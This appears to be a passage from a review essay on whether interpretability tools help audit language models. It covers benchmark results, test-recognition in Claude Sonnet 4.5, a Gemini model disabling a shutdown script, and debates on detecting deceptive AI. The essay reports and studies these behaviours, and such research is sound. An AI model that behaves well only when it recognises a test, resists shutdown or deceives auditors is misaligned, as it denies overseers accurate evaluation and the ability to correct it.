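| Extra evidence | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
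| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program compares decision trees that fit the ten answers | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully, and feature attribution worked best when it did not. Plain gradients beat the baseline by 2.6 to 2.9 points, and relevance patching, which Zhong and colleagues class with the gradient methods, beat it by 3.7 to 6.4 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues report that the other white-box methods scored within about a point of the baseline, but circuit tracing scored 2.3 points below it for models with true explanations. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

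Attribution helped more with identifying the fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues scored this from 0 to 100, with penalties for missed or wrongly named fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the baseline, 63.2 for the sparse autoencoder and 60.2 for circuit tracing. This advantage was smaller in the predictions because the investigator also had to work out thresholds, such as a risk estimate above 70.

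To see why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score each gave to a field. Whether the field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2 per cent in logit lens scores. Which field was being scored accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in logit lens scores, so colour would tend to get much the same score whatever the rule. Scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at picking out the rule's fields. The logit lens and sparse autoencoder scores evidently reflected the content of the input rather than how the model used it.

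On this test, feature attribution beat the tools that come closest to mechanistic explanation. But the test suited attribution, because the investigator needed to know which of ten labelled input features a decision depended on, and attribution methods score exactly that. The investigator didn't need to know the steps between input and output. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which doesn't cover plain gradients.

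In the last row of the table, a program given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree did about as well as plain gradients. Looking inside the model with gradients therefore helped about as much as knowing what sort of rule to look for. There may not be much more to gain from current tools either. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the investigator, and the best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

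### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models with no planted behaviours. They looked for surprising replies to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, and ran experiments to explain those replies. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a piece of code, called as randomNum(10, 2), returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. An AI investigator changed only the names of the code's two parameters, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled the model. This explanation meets Woodward's standard, and finding it required no access to the model's internals.

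Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of these experiments into a test of white-box tools. An agent reads a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would alter the frequency of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A tool that explains the behaviour should improve these estimates. The agent could consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words.

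The score is the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. It scored 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

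The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them as cause and effect. Among 479 changes that altered the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder identified the change as the cause in only three. Sometimes its descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", whose name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

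Karvonen and colleagues think white-box tools have done better in auditing games because narrow training to plant a behaviour often leaves conspicuous traces in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out, and the auditor has to work out what effect it had.

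They somewhat overstate the contrast, since sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in AuditBench too. But their explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason not to assume that success with planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones.

Karvonen and colleagues also left out the white-box methods best suited to finding causes. They let agents read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. They did not test circuits either. An auditor with full access to a model can intervene wherever she likes. For questions like the one about randomNum, she could also edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they regard their test as a stand-in for harder questions that no change to a prompt can settle.

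Some researchers recommend white-box tools mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because somebody had translated the prompts in its training data but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two models that predated the publication. Both models included the cause in their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The tools may still be valuable when nobody has noticed odd behaviour yet, which is often an auditor's situation.

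An auditor could perhaps ask a model about its own behaviour, but the answers may not draw on access to its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and their predictions became about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so the models had apparently learned about it from the examples, as any observer could, rather than from access to their internals.

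### White-box evidence in safety assessments

Developers already use white-box tools for questions that are hard to settle by changing prompts, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes how Anthropic investigated this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, subtracted it and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

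Here the model's behaviour had misled its auditors, who corrected their mistake by subtracting a direction from its internals. They found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. However, subtracting a direction might also make a model misbehave by disrupting something else. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The figure of 8 per cent may therefore depend on which direction the auditors subtracted.

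Anthropic also used white-box evidence in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a published account of the model's capabilities and safety. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, discuss this card and the one for Sonnet 4.5. They say Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model had silently recognised a test, thought about its grader, or had negative emotions it did not express. Nobody knows the correct answers, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. On this account, white-box evidence gave Anthropic possible signs of unspoken reasoning but no firm basis for ruling anything out.

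### Should use decide?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges methods by *proxy tasks*, which have a checkable result and resemble a real safety problem. Auditing games are one example. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately, and concluded that this work had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from testing them on tasks. It had expected classifiers built from their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, for example, but they mostly did not. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

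It also advises researchers to try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to being switched off. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

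Judging explanations by their use is much like judging them by their fruitfulness, since an explanation has to predict results that nobody used in devising it. Judging by use also guards against explanations that satisfy only the people who produce them. But a tool can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

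Critics reply that mechanisms matter most when behaviour is misleading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict deception and will struggle to rule it out. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* explains that a capable enough deceptive model could imitate a well-behaved one perfectly, so no test of its behaviour would reveal the deception. The essay still doubts that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

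*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks, arguing that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that tools that work without this understanding only postpone the need for it until someone has to validate them. Its example is a simple classifier that detects deception from activations. The classifier may work surprisingly well on new cases, but someone still has to establish whether it responds to deception or to something that usually accompanies it.

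The critics are right that examining a model's internals can help when its behaviour misleads, as it did with Sonnet 4.5 and with the models in *Pando* that gave false explanations. But the successful methods were simple. One used a direction derived from two prompts, the other used gradients, and neither required a circuit. Auditors could need circuits for models that hide their aims better, but proxy tasks are poorly suited to showing this because they require a known answer.

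The argument about validation is harder to dismiss. An auditor can be confident that subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations removed only its recognition of tests if she knows what else depends on that direction, which is a question about mechanism. Judging tools by their usefulness seems right for choosing which to try first, and on current evidence an auditor should start with varied prompts and the model's own explanations. If she finds nothing, she needs to know how often her tools would have missed a behaviour like the one she fears. Their success rate on planted behaviours is at best a rough guide to that.
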